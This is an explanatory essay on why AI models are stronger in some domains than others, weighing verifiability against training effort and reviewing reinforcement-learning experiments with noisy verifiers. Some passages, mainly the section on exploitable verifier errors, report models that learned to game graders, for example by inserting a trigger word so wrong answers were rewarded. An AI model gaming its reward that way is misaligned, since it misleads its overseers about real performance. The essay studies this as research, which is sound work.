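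The Claude component looks a little like the result of neglecting mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. OpenAI's more recent lead over Anthropic in mathematics, but not in software, fits the same pattern. One founder told Barber and Denain that practice on mathematics doesn't carry over to other skills as well as other training does.

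Epoch AI's author says that this evidence only weakly supports the contingent view. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training data, which might be stronger evidence, but they could be buying that data even if reinforcement learning carries over very well from one task to another. The author suggests testing models on something unusual to see whether the results still follow general capability. But outsiders don't know what is unusual for a model, because they don't know what it saw in training. Selection is also a problem, because benchmarks on which the best models do badly tend to attract more attention.

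Hidden effort matters more in a contingent world than in a deep one. In a contingent world, unequal effort could by itself produce most of the gap between AI's programming and legal abilities, so a study that leaves it out could be badly wrong. In a deep world, training on code would also improve legal work, so the gap would need another explanation, such as the nature of legal tasks.

### Proxies for effort

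Without a direct record of training effort, researchers can use proxies, which are measurable quantities that should rise and fall with effort. A noisy proxy removes only part of the bias, just as a noisy control for commercial value does. A proxy whose errors are related to verifiability can make the bias larger.

Vendor contracts reveal only part of a developer's training effort, because developers also build tasks themselves. Barber and Denain's interviewees reported a recent shift towards in-house work, partly because developers have their own expertise in some domains. For example, a developer might spend $100 million on coding tasks and $40 million on legal ones, with 70% of the coding money but only 10% of the legal money spent in-house. Its contracts would then total $30 million for coding and $36 million for law, so it would seem to favour law. Contract values can also differ when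 the tasks are the same, because vendors charge about four to five times as much for exclusive use of an environment.

Job advertisements show some of the in-house work. Kourabi and Patel note that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has advertised for AI tutors since it launched. An advertisement that names a subject is evidence of interest in it, but doesn't show how many people the company hired or how long they worked. Advertisements also miss existing staff who move to a new domain. Every AI company already employs programmers but usually not lawyers who write training tasks, so advertisements probably understate effort on coding.

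The model cards and technical reports that developers publish with their models can give actual quantities, such as DeepSeek's count of coding tasks. But developers choose what to include, and a count gives every task equal weight, however much work it took to produce. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, an automated process that turned 450,000 proposed code changes into 21,336 usable tasks, whereas a specialist may need hours to write one legal task. Comparing counts would suggest that developers put far more effort into coding than into law, when much of the difference is that coding tasks are easier to produce.

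A domain's verifiability is the same for every developer, so comparing developers could also help estimate γ, the effect of effort, if someone knew how their efforts differed. For the same reason, the comparison can't show the effect of verifiability.

Little information is available on those differences. Kourabi and Patel believe that OpenAI spends more on data than Anthropic, and that Google used less than 5% as much compute for Gemini 2.5 Pro's post-training as for its pre-training. Both are estimates for all domains combined. Companies also differ in their pre-training data, methods and size, and the effects of any of these could be mistaken for effects of effort. Vendors sell some environments to several developers, which makes the developers' training more alike and leaves less variation to study.

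### What METR saw at Anthropic

At least one outside group has seen some of the missing data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of the internal data it received, which includes "training compute in each domain", the first entry in the full record.

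Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and METR writes that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a plausible reason to withhold effort data in particular, because a table of compute and resulting scores by domain would show competitors where training is effective. Barber and Denain's interviewees also said that keeping training priorities secret was a reason to build environments in-house.

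METR could still publish its main conclusion, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and say where that conclusion relied on redacted evidence. According to Bot Mutiny, the material METR could not describe included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Readers have to trust METR's judgment on these, and they have some reason to, since METR also criticised the company. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the early warning threshold in July.

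The arrangement is limited as a way to study uneven capability because METR was investigating the speed of progress, not why it differs between domains. Anthropic also controlled the scope, and dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety midway through the investigation. Anthropic has since said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it will give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

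Even full access might not reveal what causes uneven capability. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it. A complete record from one company would show how much effort went into each domain, but the company would have chosen those domains for its own reasons, including how well its earlier models were already doing in them.

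## Checking whether success attracts investment

If developers invest more in domains where their earlier models did well, models can become more capable in one domain than in another that is just as easy to check.

### The feedback in two equations

Two equations describe the loop, one for each direction of influence:

capability = α × verifiability + γ × effort

effort = β × commercial value + κ × capability of the previous generation

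A generation is one round of model development. As before, γ (gamma) is how much capability rises with each unit of effort. The direct effect of verifiability is α (alpha), while β (beta) and κ (kappa) measure how strongly developers respond to commercial value and to past success. Putting the second equation into the first gives:

capability = α × verifiability + γβ × commercial value + γκ × capability of the previous generation

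Suppose two domains are equally verifiable and equally valuable, but models start at 10 points in one and 12 in the other, perhaps because the internet has more text about the second. The first two terms are the same for both domains, so each generation multiplies the gap by γκ. If each point of capability attracts 0.65 units of effort and each unit of effort adds 2 points, γκ is 1.3.

| Generation | Gap if γκ = 1.3 | Gap if γκ = 0.7 |
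| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 7.4 | 0.3 |

With γκ at 1.3, the gap grows from 2 to about 7.4 points in five generations, even though the two domains are equally easy to check. The leading domain received more effort because it started 2 points ahead. A researcher who looked only at the fifth generation could correctly conclude that effort widened the gap, but would not see that the head start had attracted the effort. In a larger sample, domains with a head start probably also tend to be easier to check, as programming is. If a regression left out the starting scores, some of the growth due to the head start would then look like an effect of verifiability.

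If γκ is below 1, the head start fades and capability settles at (α × verifiability + γβ × commercial value) / (1 − γκ). The feedback still magnifies lasting differences between domains. With γκ at 0.7, it multiplies them by 1/0.3, or about 3.3, so a difference in verifiability that directly adds 3 points eventually produces a gap of 10. Nobody outside the companies knows whether γκ is above or below 1, and its value may differ between domains. γκ can't stay above 1 forever, because budgets are limited and most tests have a maximum score.

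### How developers explain their choices

DeepSeek has explained unusually clearly how it chose domains by how easy they are to train on. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepSeek-R1* that they did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each evaluation took too long. As a result, the model was not much better than DeepSeek-V3 on software-engineering benchmarks. For tasks with no reliable reward, such as writing, they used human-annotated examples and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps. They expected the next version to use tools better because suitable training environments were not hard to build.

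The scores at each stage of training fit this explanation. During a stage of reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning, the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 59% to 74%, while the share of real software problems it could fix rose only from 39.6% to 44.6%. But the mathematics score had started unusually low. A related model that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone had already reached 77.9%.

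DeepSeek was responding to how quickly it could check the work, a factor missing from the effort equation above. The equation needs another term, δ × verifiability, where δ (delta) is again how much effort rises with each unit of verifiability. The software decision is evidence for δ, but we can learn little from it about κ, the response to past success.

The way developers select individual tasks provides better evidence for κ. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a model to pass a task at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, before training on it. A model with a 2% pass rate has a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, whereas one with a 0.1% pass rate has a 6% chance. Even if two domains had equally good graders, a developer using this rule would train far more on the one where its model was already slightly competent. The effect can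 reverse once a model does well, because developers may discard tasks that it passes about 70% of the time and look for harder ones.

Barber and Denain also report that coding tasks remain in demand because the market is huge and training on them has already produced "demonstrated uplift". They come close to saying directly that success attracts investment, but they also give commercial value as a reason.

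In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, Sholto Douglas, who works on scaling up reinforcement learning at Anthropic, said that AI had improved most at software engineering "in part" because the work is so verifiable. Developers have to choose between spending on compute and paying people to provide rewards and guidance, and he said the right balance for a task depends a lot on how much the model already knows about it. He also described success attracting investment to a whole method. After OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, worked well, OpenAI used ten times as much compute for its successor, o3. A general increase like this favours every domain that suits reinforcement learning, even if nobody decides to favour a particular one.

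In 2026, companies mostly gave commercial reasons for where they invested. OpenAI shut down its video app, Sora, in March. OpenAI's head of applications, Fidji Simo, had told employees that the company was pausing "side quests" to focus on coding and business users, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026). Quartz reports that she called Anthropic's recent gains a "wake-up call". eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at over $65 billion and OpenAI's at about $40 billion, and says OpenAI was moving resources to its coding agent, Codex.

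Google reacted similarly. According to The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic*, the company formed a team to improve its models' programming, partly because its own researchers thought Anthropic's coding tools were better. The Information later reported that Google was reorganising the team to catch up in the most lucrative uses of AI.

OpenAI and Google invested more in coding when their own models were behind, so a rival's success attracted their investment. For the industry as a whole, κ could be positive even if each company's effort rises with its rivals' capability and falls with its own. A researcher who compared companies might find that weak coding performance comes before heavy investment in coding, and wrongly conclude that success doesn't attract investment.

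Executives' stated reasons are only partial evidence. Axios suggests that OpenAI wanted to impress investors before a possible stock-market listing, which would give its executives a reason to talk about business customers regardless of what its researchers thought. The press reports also don't show whether coding would have been so lucrative if code had been hard to check.

### Verifiers have to be built

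Both equations treat verifiability as a fixed property of a domain, but it depends partly on what people have built. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei notes that preparing answer keys or tests makes checking easier, but not always trivial. If the task is to name a Dutch football player, a list of famous players helps check the answer, but someone still has to look up an obscure name.

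Office work is a recent example of a domain that companies are making checkable. Barber and Denain describe a copy of Excel in which the model turns raw data into a table of revenue by region, and a program compares the table with a reference solution. In a copy of the Bloomberg terminal, which financial firms use to look up market data, a program checks the growth rates the model calculated for a list of companies. Real requests at work rarely come with a reference solution, so somebody has to write one. Builders also have to revise the checking program many times, because models find ways to score well without doing the task. One researcher at an AI developer complained that many copied websites are too buggy to be useful.

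Software engineering also became easier to check because people worked on the problem. *SWE-RM* (2025) describes two obstacles to training models on software engineering tasks. Automated pipelines produce many of the tests without anyone checking their quality, so the reward can be wrong, and running the code slows training down. The paper proposes using a separate model that scores code without running it and gives a finer score than pass or fail. It appeared less than a year after DeepSeek had given slow evaluation as its reason for limiting such training, and DeepSeek later trained a model on thousands of coding tasks. A 2026 rating of software engineering as highly verifiable therefore partly reflects the results of investment.

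Building a verifier makes sense only if the work is common or valuable enough. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink note that a training environment is a fixed cost, which a developer can recover only if people perform the task often. If an environment and its graders cost $300,000 and automating the task saves $1 each time, the investment pays for itself in under four months when people do the task a million times a year, but takes 30 years when they do it 10,000 times.

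Salaries provide little support for the prediction that more valuable work is easier to check. Across 888 occupations, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink found no clear relationship between average salary and their index of how feasible it is to train AI on an occupation's work with reinforcement learning. With seniority held equal, their estimate implies that an occupation with double the salary scores between 5.4 points lower and 2.0 points higher on the 100-point index. Salary is a poor measure of commercial value, though, since a low-paid task can be worth a lot if millions of people do it. The index also doesn't measure whether anyone has built a grader for the work.

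### Lessons from economics

In *Directed Technical Change* (2002), Daron Acemoglu models inventors who work on whatever they expect to be most profitable. A price effect encourages them to improve the production of scarce, expensive things, and a market size effect encourages them to develop technologies that many people can use. For an AI developer, the price effect favours legal work, where each hour saved is worth a lot, and the market size effect favours programming, where many people already pay for AI. In Acemoglu's model, the market size effect is stronger when buyers can easily substitute one product for another.

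*Unnatural Experiments?* (2000), by Timothy Besley and Anne Case, examines government policies that respond to the conditions they are supposed to influence. American states set their own benefits for workers injured on the job. If states tend to cut benefits when employers are struggling, a comparison between states will mix the effect of lower benefits with that of a weak economy. Training effort raises the same problem, because developers consider how well their models are doing when they decide how much effort to spend.

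Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, build a mathematical model of a loop much like the one in the two equations. Doing a task produces data, the data makes AI more productive at the task, and this affects how much of the task the economy produces with AI. AI's productivity at task i is:

productivity = f_i × D_i^η

Here D_i is the amount of data the task has produced so far. The exponent η (eta) is between 0 and 1, so each extra unit of data helps less than the last. The factor f_i measures how well the task turns data into productivity, but it can also be read as how fast the task produces useful data. Farboodi and colleagues give verifiability as one reason this speed could differ between tasks.

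The other important quantity is σ (sigma), which measures how easily the economy can substitute the output of one task for that of another. Among the tasks that AI performs, output is proportional to productivity raised to the power σ. Since output is also the source of new data:

growth of D_i is proportional to f_i^σ × D_i^(ση)

If ση is below 1, doubling a task's data less than doubles the rate at which new data arrives, so tasks with less data eventually catch up. If ση is above 1, doubling the data more than doubles the rate, so the lead of a task with more data can keep growing. Farboodi and colleagues prove that when tasks also differ enough in f, the imbalance grows without limit and AI never takes over all the tasks. Here ση has the same role as γκ in the simpler equations.

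Farboodi and colleagues set η to 0.2 in their illustrations, which puts the threshold at σ = 5. Suppose σ is 2 and one task's f is 1.5 times another's. The ratio of their data settles at (f_i/f_j)^(σ/(1 − ση)), or 1.5^(2/0.6), which is about 3.9. The first task's productivity is then 1.5 × 3.9^0.2, or about 2.0 times the second's. The feedback has increased the first task's advantage from 50% to almost 100%, regardless of which task started with more data.

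The baseline model assumes that the tasks with more data at the start also have an f at least as high as the others. This simplifies the analysis and may be realistic, but it is also why the two explanations are hard to separate in practice. If the task that starts ahead is also easier to verify, we can't tell from the later gap alone which advantage mattered.

Data from one task can also improve AI's performance at another. Farboodi and colleagues show that if every task can benefit from every other, directly or through a chain of related tasks, AI eventually takes over almost all of them, whatever the values of σ and η. Progress can still be uneven along the way, because data from a core group of closely related tasks may mostly improve performance within that group and help little elsewhere. Mathematics and programming could be such a group, and if so, some of AI's present unevenness would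 be temporary.

The model shows what could happen but doesn't test whether it does. Farboodi and colleagues assume that cheaper compute and better algorithms help every task equally, so data and f must explain all the differences. They also treat data as a by-product of ordinary work. They acknowledge that developers pay lawyers, doctors and other professionals to produce data separately for tasks AI can't yet do. They expect this phase to pass, but it is when a developer's choice of domains matters most.

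### Lags, early scores and instruments

A common way to address reverse causation is to use a lagged predictor, for example by comparing this year's capability with last year's effort. This year's capability can't have caused last year's effort. This approach assumes that no lasting feature of a domain both attracts effort and makes the domain easier for AI.

That assumption probably fails here. Suppose models score 10 points in one domain and 12 in another every year, because the second is permanently easier for them. Developers spend $1 million on each domain for every point it scored the previous year, and the spending has no effect. Last year's spending would still predict this year's scores perfectly, and each $1 million would appear to add one point.

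Controlling for the previous year's capability would reduce the bias but not remove it, because test scores are noisy. Developers also plan ahead. For example, Barber and Denain's interviewees already expected training on office work to grow in 2026. If models then improved at office work, the training would have come before the improvement, but it would have grown partly because people expected it to succeed.

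Researchers could also score how verifiable each task was before the training began. Spending in 2026 can't have affected how easy a task was to check in 2022. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink took a similar precaution with salaries and seniority by repeating their analysis for jobs people held in October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The results were nearly the same. But their verifiability ratings can't serve as early scores, because recent models produced them and the rating guide accounts for advances in using AI as a judge.

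Scores of how easy each domain was to check in 2022 rule out reverse causation from later spending, but they work only if whatever made a domain easy to check didn't also help AI in some other way. That is hard to believe for programming, because the commercial value of software encouraged both automatic testing and investment in AI. Early scores also go out of date. If someone built a good grader for contracts in 2025, contract work would still be classed as hard to check based on its 2022 score, and any improvement the grader caused would look like evidence against verifiability as a cause.

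An instrumental variable, or instrument, is something that changes the supposed cause but has no other connection to the outcome. Besley and Case used the share of women in a state's legislature as an instrument for injury benefits. They assumed that this share influences the benefits but has no separate link to the labour market.

For AI, one could look for a historical accident that made some domains easier to check. Suppose an old law requires certain professions to publish the answers to their licensing exams, which gives developers answer keys. On a 10-point scale, these professions are 2 points more verifiable than others, and models score 6 percentage points higher in them. Dividing 6 by 2 gives an apparent effect of 3 percentage points per point of verifiability.

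Models can also learn from the published answers before reinforcement learning begins. If training on them adds 4 percentage points by itself, the true effect is only (6 − 4) / 2 = 1. A weaker instrument would make the error larger. If the law had raised verifiability by only half a point, the same 4 percentage points would inflate the estimate by 8 instead of 2.

Even with a perfect instrument for verifiability, a researcher could estimate only its total effect, because developers would respond by training more on easily checked domains. Finding the direct effect requires a second instrument, one that changes training effort. Decisions by website owners are one candidate. Barber and Denain note that Amazon has blocked most AI agents and sued Perplexity over its shopping tool, while OpenAI has worked with Shopify and Stripe. Blocking agents limits how much they can practise on a site but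 doesn't make it harder to check whether they ordered the right item.

This instrument would be valid only if owners made these decisions for reasons unrelated to how well AI can shop. Amazon may have objected because shopping agents had become good enough to matter commercially. Blocking also makes a site harder to replay, so the comparison would mix the effects of replayability and effort. Developers can also avoid the block by building a copy of the site, and they are most likely to do this for the most valuable sites.

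### When investment is part of the verifiability explanation

Someone who thinks verifiability matters most can reply that if developers spend more on coding because programs can grade it, that spending is one way verifiability improves capability.

The reply works for questions about the total effect, such as how much a new grader for contracts would improve legal AI. Within one generation, the total effect is α + γδ, and any later investment attracted by that success adds to it. In the earlier invented example, 4 of the 6 percentage points came from extra compute. If developers added that compute because the work was easy to check, the total effect is all 6 points. DeepSeek's account of its software training suggests that developers sometimes base such decisions on how easy the work is to check.

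The reply fails for questions about the direct effect, α, and when something other than verifiability caused the investment. If developers had added the compute because the domain was lucrative, verifiability would account for only 2 of the 6 percentage points. In the example where two domains started at 10 and 12, effort produced the entire final gap of 7.4 points, and verifiability contributed nothing.

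OpenAI's shift towards coding in 2026 is harder to classify. The company was responding to Anthropic's commercial success, which suggests that money was the cause. But Anthropic might have had much less to sell if code had been hard to check. If so, some of OpenAI's new investment was an indirect effect of verifiability.

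## What controlled training experiments have shown

Researchers can train the same small model twice, changing one cause and holding the others fixed. They decide how much training each copy gets, so these comparisons measure direct effects rather than total effects.

### Random errors in the verifier

A verifier can reward a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, combine both error rates in one number, Youden's index:

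J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

The true-positive rate is the share of correct answers that the verifier rewards, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it rewards. A verifier that rewards 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones has a J of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. J is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that rewards answers at random, and negative for one that rewards wrong answers more often than correct ones.

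GRPO, the most common training method, weights attempts as in the earlier example of eight solutions, but usually also divides each weight by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, σ. Rad and colleagues show that the weight of a correct answer is then J/σ higher than that of a wrong one on average. If p is the share of the model's answers that are wrong, it changes at this rate:

rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

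Here η (eta) is the learning rate. Every factor except J is positive, so wrong answers become rarer if J is above zero, become more common if it is below zero, and show no systematic change if it is exactly zero. With a J of 0.5, the model learns roughly half as fast but should reach the same level if training continues for long enough.

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems. They scored each program with tests, then flipped some of the scores at random. They kept the model, the problems and the 1,410 training steps the same, and ran each setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 validation problems on its first attempt.

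| J | Wrong answers rewarded | Correct answers rejected | Solved after training | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The results fit the predicted boundary at J = 0. When J was positive, the gain was roughly proportional to J, as expected if errors slow learning and training stops early. When J was negative, the model got worse much faster than the formula predicts for a J so close to zero. Rad and colleagues suggest this may be partly because a deteriorating model writes longer answers, and the training software gave no reward to answers over the length limit.

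The two settings with a J of 0.3 differ by 1.4 points, or about eight problems. The formula predicts a difference in this direction because, at the model's starting success rate, J/σ is more than twice as large when the verifier rejects most correct answers (σ is about 0.19) as when it rewards most wrong ones (σ is about 0.44). The experiment covered only two passes through the problems, too few to show whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up.

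In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B for about 33 passes over 374 simple Python problems from the MBPP benchmark. Each time a problem came up, they inverted the scores of all 16 attempts at it with a set probability. Training without these errors raised the model's average score on 90 validation problems from 48.7% to 89.0%.

| Error rate | J | Difference from error-free training, in points | 95% interval |
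| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.8 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 0.6 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 0.4 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 0.2 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |

The loss was under 1 point at every error rate tested up to 20%, but the intervals include larger losses. The intervals reflect only the differences between three to six training runs per setting, all tested on the same 90 problems. A different set of problems could give different results.

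The earlier example of eight solutions shows how a model can still learn when some scores are inverted. The two correct solutions had weights of +0.75 and the other six had −0.25. Inverting all eight scores turns these weights into −0.75 and +0.25. If this happens 20% of the time, the average weights are +0.45 and −0.15, which still favour the correct solutions.

Errors on individual attempts seem to do more damage than errors on whole groups, because they can change which attempts in a group look best. With a 10% error rate, inverting whole groups left the final score at 88.3%, compared with 88.4% without errors, while inverting single attempts lowered it to 86.3%. The 86.3% figure comes from only two runs.

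These losses are much smaller than in *Rate or Fate?*. With a J of 0.7, Rad's model kept 73% of the gain from error-free training, whereas Plesner and colleagues' model kept about 98% with a J of 0.6 and 79% with a J of 0.2. Their longer training probably explains part of the difference, since it gives a slower learner time to catch up. Another reason may be that they penalised answers without a code block and never added errors to that penalty. Early in training, their model often ran out of space before finishing an answer, so some of its 40-point gain may have come from learning to finish, which the errors did little to prevent.

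If errors mainly slow learning, cheap practice can compensate for an unreliable verifier. The formula implies that a model needs roughly 2.5 times as many attempts with a J of 0.4 as with a perfect verifier. If it needs 100,000 attempts with a perfect verifier, it needs about 150,000 more with the weaker one. Those extra attempts would cost $1,500 at one cent each, but $150 million at $1,000 each, a plausible price for a biology experiment. The value of an accurate verifier therefore depends on replayability.

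Real verifiers are more accurate in some domains than in others. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. In one of them, automatic checkers accepted 86–93% of correct mathematics answers on average but only 35–58% of correct general science answers, often because the wording differed from the answer key. J can't exceed this acceptance rate, the true-positive rate, so it was at most 0.58 for science. By the same scaling, training on those science questions would take at least 1.7 times as long as with a perfect checker.

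Some models improve even when the rewards carry no information. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Shao and colleagues in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Models from other families improved little or got worse. One proposed explanation is that the Qwen model had seen the test during pre-training. When given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Other researchers point to a bias in the training algorithm or to the model's general strength. Researchers who only compare scores before and after training can therefore attribute gains to a verifier that the model would have made without it.

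### Errors that a model can exploit

Outside experiments, verifiers usually make the same mistakes repeatedly. For example, a weak set of tests accepts the same faulty program every time.

Suppose two verifiers each reward 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, which gives both a J (true-positive rate minus false-positive rate) of 0.6. One makes its mistakes at random. The other accepts every wrong answer that contains a certain phrase, and at first 20% of wrong answers do. As the model learns to use the phrase, the second verifier's false-positive rate rises towards 100% and its J falls towards −0.2. The two verifiers would have scored the same on an accuracy test before training.

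Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Egashira and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic tasks with correct and faulty verifiers. With a correct verifier, the model reached 85.6% accuracy. When the verifier also accepted wrong answers containing the trigger word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. When the trigger was instead an answer that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. Gupta and Joshi conclude from this and other studies that the damage depends less on how often a verifier makes mistakes than on whether the model can find those mistakes and exploit them repeatedly.

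When a language model acts as the judge in training, its scores can rise while the trained model gets worse. Plesner and colleagues trained a model to write programs, using a judge to predict whether each program would pass instead of running the tests. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's best score was 87.1%, compared with 90.0% when they ran the tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, its score peaked at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%, even as the scores the judge gave it rose. They did only one training run with each judge, and the judges differed in more than their error rates.

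Some persistent errors do little harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) compared the original MBPP tests, about three per problem, with a separate set of about 105 per problem. Under the analysis plan, which was public before the main results existed, a difference of up to 1.5 points counted as negligible. Both versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model were trained on the same 250 problems for 400 steps, with five runs each.

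The model that trained with more tests scored only 0.20 points higher on new problems, with an upper bound of 0.75. This comparison used the larger set of tests to score both models, which should have favoured the model trained with it. Results for two other small models were also within the 1.5-point margin.

The original tests did reward bad code. They inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, and nearly half of the programs that passed them but failed the larger set were actually wrong. But the untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs, and training did not make them more common, even in a follow-up that ran twice as long. The model seems never to have learned to exploit the gaps in the tests. For simple programming problems and small models, then, better tests add little once there are a few reasonable ones. Zhang makes no claim about larger models.

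Checking the reasoning as well as the final answer can make a verifier harder to fool, because a model no longer gets full credit for reaching the right number through a lucky mistake. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested this on arithmetic word problems. Rewarding correct intermediate steps along with correct answers improved first-attempt success on the hardest problems by 4–5%.

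### Why noisy scores don't reproduce a domain with no agreed answer

Even if a model can learn to program when 30% of the scores are wrong, the experiments don't show that it can learn legal drafting from lawyers who disagree 30% of the time. The experiments start with correct scores and corrupt some of them, so every answer is still right or wrong. When good lawyers disagree about whether a clause is too cautious, there may be no correct score to corrupt, in which case J has no definite value.

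Disagreement also differs from random error. If lawyers were unreliable judges of the same fact, averaging more of their scores would bring the result closer to the correct answer. Suppose instead that 70% of lawyers prefer cautious clauses and 30% prefer bold ones. Averaging more scores still removes the randomness, but the model then learns to write whatever the majority likes rather than getting closer to a correct answer.

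In the programming experiments, the researchers kept the original tests and used them to measure how much the model had learned. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the training record alone can't replace such a measurement. A verifier that accepts every correct answer may also accept some wrong ones. It gives the same rewards whether all the answers it accepts are correct or a third of them are wrong, so training proceeds in the same way and leaves the same record. A monitoring program that uses only this record therefore can't distinguish the two cases.

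As a solution, Moya and colleagues propose auditing some of the accepted answers with a more reliable source. In programming, someone can run more tests or read the code. In a field without agreed answers, the audit may be just one more opinion.

Grading guides, or rubrics, can make opinions more consistent, but they also add a problem. Gupta and Joshi cite Mahmoud and colleagues' study of medical answers. When a weak model was the judge, the share of new rubric credits that were wrong grew from 39% to 65% during training. A strong judge showed no such trend, but other judges who didn't use the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The strong judge applied the rubric more accurately, but the rubric apparently left out much of what makes an answer good.

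Adding noise to a programming task's scores changes only one of Wei's five conditions for verifiability, how closely the check tracks real quality. Everyone still agrees on what a working program is, a computer can still check thousands of programs quickly, and the model has already read plenty of code. The task therefore keeps most of the advantages that legal drafting lacks.

### Pre-training exposure

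Outsiders don't know what data a commercial model was trained on, so Zhang and colleagues trained their own models from scratch. The models had 100 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and learned from 10 billion tokens of synthetic word problems. Each problem required a chain of arithmetic operations, and the same chain could appear in a story about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. A solution counted as correct only if every step and the final answer were right.

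To vary exposure, the researchers pre-trained each model on problems of 2 to 20 operations in familiar kinds of story, and on problems of only two operations in a new kind of story. The share of pre-training text made up of these new-story problems differed for each model. Every model then went through the same reinforcement learning on 200,000 problems of 2 to 20 operations, half of them in the new setting, with the same verifier and amount of practice.

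When the new setting made up 0% or 0.1% of pre-training, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the model's skills to it. When the setting made up 1%, the transfer succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations. Pass@128, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 128 attempts, improved by up to 60%.

This is good evidence that pre-training exposure affects what a model can learn from reinforcement learning. All the models got the same practice on checkable problems, but some had too little pre-training exposure to benefit much from it. Practice helped almost not at all at 0.1% exposure and a great deal at 1%, so no fixed share of the improvement can be attributed to either practice or exposure. The threshold could be anywhere between those levels, and the main results have no confidence intervals.

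In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept pre-training the same, using problems with 2 to 10 operations, then ran reinforcement learning on problems from one of four ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations. The 11–14 range was at what they call the model's edge of competence, where it usually failed but solved some problems within 128 attempts.

Practice at this edge produced the clearest gains. It raised pass@128 by up to 42% and helped with problems of 15 to 20 operations as well as those of 11 to 14. On problems of 2 to 10 operations, no kind of practice improved pass@128, because the model could already solve almost all of them with enough attempts. Practice did help it solve them more often on its first attempt. Practice on the hardest range gave the model too few successes to learn from.

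The formula from *Rate or Fate?* helps explain why the edge matters. With a perfect verifier, a model learns a problem at a speed proportional to [p(1 − p)]^1.5, where p is the chance of a wrong answer. A model that succeeds half the time learns about 4.6 times as fast as one that succeeds 10% of the time and about 127 times as fast as one that succeeds 1% of the time.

The edge of the model's ability moves as the model improves, because problems it once could not solve become merely difficult. Zhang and colleagues recommend retesting the model periodically and using the results to choose new practice problems.

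The experiments also compared ways of using a fixed amount of compute. Some models were trained only with reinforcement learning. Others were first trained on worked solutions to problems at the edge of their ability, a stage called mid-training, and then with reinforcement learning using the remaining compute. The combination beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. A record of total compute per domain would not show this difference, so researchers who control for training effort also need to know how developers divided it.

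### Six domains with the same number of examples

AI may be better at mathematics and code only because developers train it on more of both. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) removed part of that advantage by using 3,000 training examples in each of six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. The examples came from the team's GURU collection of 92,000 checkable problems. The team trained copies of Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on each domain separately and on all six together, then tested every copy in all the domains.

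Models improved at mathematics, code and science even when they had trained only in another domain. They improved meaningfully at logic, simulation and table tasks only when their training included examples of those tasks. The pattern was similar for both sizes of model.

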